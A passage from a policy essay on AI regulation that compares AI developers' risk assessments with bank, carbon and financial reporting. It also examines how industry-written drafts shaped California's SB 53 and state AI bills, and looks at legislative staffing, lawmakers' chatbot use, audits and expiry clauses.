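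Amazon and Meta belong to a group of companies that would rather count the emissions their purchases prevent. If the solar farm replaces coal power that emits 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the owner could claim to have prevented 80 tonnes, twice what its data centre caused. This approach encourages companies to pay for solar farms where the grid is dirtiest, while hourly matching encourages them to pay for batteries and plants that run at night, which a grid needs to stop burning fossil fuels altogether. Opponents of hourly matching also warn that its higher costs would reduce the amount of clean power companies buy.

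Each method gives credit for what its supporters already do. The dispute is still healthier than the one over goodwill, because large companies with expertise are on both sides and have a reason to expose flaws in each other's proposals. The result could also change what companies report under California's law without a vote in the legislature.

### What carries over to AI

The banks' incentive is the part of the precedent that applies most directly to AI developers. A bank that reports less risk needs less capital, and a developer that finds less risk can release a model sooner and with fewer safeguards. If developers behave like the banks that Begley and colleagues studied, their assessments will be least reliable when a competitor is about to overtake them. No comparable study of AI developers exists, partly because they have nothing like a bank's daily results to check their assessments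 against.

| | Company accounts | Bank trading risk | Greenhouse gases | Severe AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dollars | Dollars of possible loss | Tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent | None agreed |
| Author of the method | FASB | Each bank, within the Basel rules | An institute and a business council | Each developer |
| Outside check | Licensed auditors | Supervisors, who count exceptions | Independent verifiers, under California's law | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028, none required in California |
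| Result of a bad figure | Lawsuits and SEC penalties | A higher capital requirement | State penalties | State penalties |

A regulator cannot easily set a floor without an agreed unit. The Basel Committee could set its floor at 72.5% because the formula and the banks' models both produce an amount of money. AI developers may rate the same risk differently, as "high" or "medium", and no formula converts one developer's ratings into another's. Computing power has a unit, but it measures how much work went into training a model, and a small model may be more dangerous than a large one. Regulators could instead require every developer to adopt particular safeguards, such as a minimum standard for protecting model weights.

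Supervisors also get about 250 chances a year to compare a bank's estimate with what happened. An AI developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 may be wrong by a factor of 100 without anyone finding out. Smaller failures happen more often, so a developer could predict how many attempts to get around its filters would succeed, and outsiders could make the attempts and count the successes. The banks' habit of adding fees to their results suggests that someone other than the developer should choose what to count.

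Financial auditors need a licence, follow common standards and, as Waymire and Basu point out, face heavy liability if they let a company misreport. AI has no equivalent profession yet. An AI auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but has no accepted standard for deciding whether those tests were good enough. The Ernst & Young case suggests that licences and liability would help less with forecasts, and a claim that a model is safe to release is largely a forecast. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

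The UPS case suggests a better use of liability. Courts can compare a forecast with what the company believed at the time, even if they cannot decide whether the forecast was right. SB 53 already requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents, and a law that also required them to keep their internal risk estimates would let investigators make the same comparison.

FASB's funding would be easy to copy. A compulsory fee on AI developers, scaled to their size, could pay full-time experts to write AI standards, so the experts would not depend on employers or sponsors. Whoever approved the budget would gain some control over the experts, as the SEC did over FASB. The experts would also still need information from developers, and the goodwill case shows that a salaried board can adopt much of what the industry suggests.

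## What weakens an industry draft's hold

Legislatures have several ways to loosen the hold of a supplied draft, and probably the cheapest is to publish who wrote it.

### Naming the author

A legislator who knows that a company wrote a clause can read it with that company's interests in mind. Daniel Kildee voted against the swaps bill after learning that Citigroup's lobbyists had drafted it, though the House passed it.

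California already publishes some information about who shapes a bill. The Legislature's floor analysis of SB 53 named the three advocacy groups behind the bill, but that covers only the original proposal, and the most important changes came later. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the legislature has no online record of who changes a bill. When the news site asked for documents, the Senate Rules Committee released letters that dozens of organisations had sent to other committees, but nothing sent directly to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, or his staff.

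The committee relied on an exemption in the state's open records law for "Correspondence of and to individual Members of the Legislature and their staff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Government Code*). The exemption allows officials to withhold this correspondence but does not require it. It applies to every subject, and the California State Assembly's *Legislative Open Records Act Request* (2024) cites it in reply to a request for members' emails. The Assembly's *Procedure for Examining Assembly Legislative Records* also lists preliminary drafts as exempt, so the public may not see how a text changed between published versions.

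Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said the discussions behind the late changes included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, a list that excludes almost no one. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Mebust added that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had held talks with the trade group TechNet. When reporters asked who had made individual edits, the office said it could not answer.

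Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the clearest account of any one cut. Gandhi told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the damage that protected insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. The final bill protected far fewer whistleblowers. Nobody has given a similar account of why the audits were dropped.

Legislators have good reasons to keep some correspondence private. People write to them about illness and debt, and staff need room to try out bad ideas. These reasons don't apply to wording a company proposes for a public law. A narrower rule could require sponsors to publish any text an outside group supplied and name anyone who asked for a deletion. Companies could still make requests by phone, or through a trade association without revealing which member wanted the change.

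States differ in how far their public records laws cover legislators' papers. *LD 753* (Caswell, 2021) analyses a proposal to remove some of the exemptions that keep legislators' drafts and working papers private in Maine. Connecticut's legislature is subject to the state's freedom of information law, according to *Legislative bodies* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press). Even so, Workday sent its model bill to a Connecticut senator before the public knew the model existed. A right to request records mostly helps people who already suspect that a relevant record exists.

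Press exposure may have done more to weaken the hold of Workday's model bill. Pham and colleagues found fewer bills resembling it in early 2025, after The Record had published the text. But by then legislators had another text to start from, because Colorado had passed its own law on AI decisions in May 2024. The count would also have missed bills based on the model if a sponsor or lobbyist had reworded them after the bad publicity.

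### Rival drafts

Opponents of a clause need alternative language to propose, and unions and civil rights groups have begun to supply it. The Communications Workers of America's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* would cover systems that "primarily make or assist in employment decisions". That would include the retailer's software that ranked 400 job applicants, which Workday's "controlling factor" test might not have covered. Workers could ask for a human review of any decision, and unions could test the systems for bias themselves.

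CWA also cites a set of model laws on workplace surveillance from a committee linked to the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The UC Berkeley Labor Center was developing another set, and Consumer Reports was working on an improved version of Colorado's law. A legislator who distrusts Workday's draft therefore has several others to choose from.

More bills match the Lawyers' Committee's Online Civil Rights Act than match Workday's model, but the count is of introduced bills, which can lose their best clauses later. For example, CWA says a New York committee "gutted" the BOT Act, a workplace technology bill the union had considered a good start.

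The groups behind these drafts also have their own interests. CWA wants to ban using AI to identify union organisers or to favour non-union workers for promotion. Both bans would protect workers and also help unions keep members. Unions have backed bills that stop AI from replacing particular jobs, including a 2024 California law on community college teachers. That law clearly benefits teachers, but its effect on students depends on how good the alternative would have been.

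Advocacy groups are not always independent of each other or of the industry. CWA based its criteria on a presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose Matt Scherer was a leading critic of Workday's model bill. The same presentation counted Workday bills in at least 11 states by October 2024, but Pham and colleagues found only nine matching bills in total. The presentation probably used a looser test, which a group campaigning against a model bill has reason to prefer. San Francisco Public Press reports that AI companies directly fund some of the safety organisations that urged states not to demand too much transparency.

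Advocates' drafts can contain mistakes too. Pham and colleagues found that three definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 refer to one another in a circle. This may need only a small clarification, or it may leave a loophole. The bill closely follows the Lawyers' Committee's text, so the problem may have come from that template.

A broader objection applies to every outside author. On two issues covered in a 2015 blog post for LSE, state legislators had tended to start from interest groups' models instead of laws that other states had tried. The researchers questioned whether states that copy this way are still experimenting with policy. The objection is weaker when the group publishes its draft under its own name. Critics could read the Lawyers' Committee's December 2023 model, whereas Workday had marked its text confidential. But someone in the legislature still needs time to compare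 the two drafts.

### Staff who can rewrite a draft

Legislatures with more resources copy less. Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, compared nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread across the states between 1982 and 2014. They counted how often each word appeared in two bills and calculated

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / [√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …)],

where a₁ is the number of times the first word appears in one bill and b₁ is the number of times it appears in the other. They multiplied the result by 100 and gave each state its highest score against any earlier adopter. For example, Indiana's 2000 law on parents who leave a newborn in safe hands scored 71 against the Texas law of 1999. Indiana had copied passages but lowered the age limit for the child and protected the identity of the person who left it.

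This method measures shared vocabulary and ignores word order. "The company may sue the customer" and "The customer may sue the company" contain the same words, so the pair scores 100.

The researchers ranked legislatures by staff funding, length of session and members' pay. Their model predicted that a law in California, which ranked highest, would score about 21 points lower than one in New Hampshire, which ranked lowest. With a different index, the gap was 14 points. Staff funding seemed to matter most. With session length and pay held constant, an extra $100,000 of staff spending per legislator was associated with a score 3.9 points lower. The estimate was similar in a version of the model with weaker statistical assumptions, but it was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for staff funding in particular is suggestive at best.

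The study measured copying from other states, and the copied text may or may not have started with an interest group. Interest groups had written models for six of the 12 policies, and states were more likely to adopt those six. Copying sometimes caused obvious errors. Governor Jay Nixon of Missouri vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake legislators had copied from an ALEC model.

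Copied laws may also work less well. A later study by Jansa and Robert Dorrell Jr., described in Route Fifty (2022), found that copying reduced the success of laws on bullying, youth vaping and organ donation by about 12%. Jansa suggested that states that skip the usual negotiations miss practical problems and win less support from the people who have to carry out the law. States that copy may also have weaker agencies, which could produce the same result. Jansa still thought a copied policy was better than none.

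More staff may make less difference to AI bills than these results imply. Hansen and Jansa (2020), in *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures*, extended the work to 18 policies and found that states rewrote complex policies more than simple ones. Legislatures with few resources rewrote the complex ones about as much as richer legislatures did. AI laws are usually complex, so even a small office may change much of a supplied draft, though it might still leave the most important definition as written.

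Regulators need technical staff too, and some lack them. Hawaii's consumer protection office had to ask legislators for money to hire a single technologist to help with the chatbot bill. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services has to review reports of serious incidents at AI developers and publish a summary every year from 2027. Its staff will have to judge whether a company's explanation for losing control of a model makes sense. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in both government and civil society with money from outside the industry.

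### Legislators with chatbots

AI tools could give a legislator some of the help that a larger staff would provide. McNally, in *A State of the Art Welcome*, cites a National Conference of State Legislatures survey which found that 44% of legislative staff used AI in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. The share of offices with a formal AI policy rose only from 20% to 23.5%.

Legislators can use AI for research and drafting that a lobbyist might otherwise have offered to do. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes how legislators in South Dakota use chatbots. The state has the smallest legislative staff in the country, according to John McCullough, who heads the office that helps members draft bills. Senator Amber Hulse had two days to find out which states require people to report suicide threats. She used AI summaries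 to work out where to look, and her research helped a colleague amend his bill. John Hughes, a lawyer who seldom deals with property tax, used the chatbot Grok to fit a tax proposal into existing state law, but a committee rejected the proposal.

Representative Scott Odenbach has asked Grok for first drafts of bills, though he could not recall which ones. Grok's maker, xAI, is subject to state AI laws and has gone to court over one of them. Nothing suggests that Odenbach used Grok for an AI bill. A legislator who did would be starting from text produced by a regulated company's product, and might not remember doing so later.

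Chatbots also make it easier to borrow from other states. Nick Hoheisel, a Kansas representative, told KXCV (2026) that he pastes language from a bill into a chatbot and asks which states already have it in law. The answer could reveal that a draft is a copy, or it could give him more text to copy. Hoheisel has also received false answers. When McCullough asked a chatbot about an obscure legislative issue, it cited a South Dakota law that did not exist, then attributed the law to North Dakota, which didn't have it either.

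Kent Roe, who runs all his drafts through Grok, recommends asking the same question ten times and trusting the answer if nine replies are similar. This tests consistency, but the chatbot could be consistently wrong. KMUW (2026) reports that the Kansas legislature's technology chief thinks AI should stay out of drafting for now because adding or dropping a single "not" can change what a bill means. In South Dakota, McCullough's lawyers review every bill before it joins the session's list. They look for conflicts with existing law, which is a different job from noticing whom a clause benefits.

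Nobody seems to have measured whether bills written with AI contain more or less supplied text. The examples from South Dakota and Kansas suggest that legislators could rely less on lobbyists for research but reuse more text from other states, including text that industry has already shaped. There is even less evidence about how lobbyists use the same tools.

AI can help legislatures read bills as well as write them. Staff of both parties in Iowa's House used a program called Legible to analyse and track more than 2,000 bills in 2025, McNally reports. Washington State's legislature, which is rewriting its AI policy, is considering whether the prompts that staff type into chatbots are public records. If they are, a reporter could discover that someone had pasted in a company's draft and asked the chatbot to rewrite it in the style of a Washington statute.

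### Audits, expiry dates and the power to amend

Once a law has passed, an outside audit can show whether a company does what its documents promise, even if the company helped write the rule. No results are available yet from mandatory audits of frontier developers, because Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028. The audits that California dropped would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so a company with a weak protocol could have passed.

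An auditor chosen and paid by the developer also has a reason to be lenient, and Ernst & Young's tolerance of its clients' goodwill estimates shows that licensing auditors does not remove the problem. According to the Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have addressed part of it by requiring developers to publish how much access outside assessors had before a model's release, whether the assessors were independent, and what the developer had forbidden them to disclose. The enacted law requires developers to disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, so a reader can learn that a developer hired a testing firm but not that the contract prevented the firm from publishing bad news.

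Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argues that without audits, enforcement depends on whistleblowers and incident reports. The September amendments weakened both by removing protection for contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and by limiting most reportable incidents to those that had already hurt someone.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a different outside check, in which the government would license several private bodies to certify that developers meet a high standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Competition between the bodies might produce better and cheaper tests, but it might also reward whichever body demanded least. The proposal includes measures meant to prevent this. The government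 would have to know enough about the tests to tell whether a cheaper one was also less strict.

An expiry date removes the usual advantage of an existing text, because its supporters have to win another vote to keep it. Whether this helps the public depends on which clause expires. The June 2026 draft in Congress would have blocked certain state AI laws for only three years, so companies would have had to ask for an extension. If a duty to report incidents expired after three years, companies would only have to block its renewal.

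Regulators can update a rule sooner if the law lets them change its definitions. For example, the July version of SB 53 would have defined a large developer by computing power until 1 January 2027, when a definition written by the attorney general was to replace it. If the attorney general had not written one by then, the old definition would have stayed in force. The attorney general would have had to consult academics, industry and others, and could not have extended the law to less wealthy developers without the legislature's approval.

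Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology can only make recommendations, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. Even if it finds that dangerous models now need far less computing power than the law's threshold, the threshold will not change until the legislature passes another bill.
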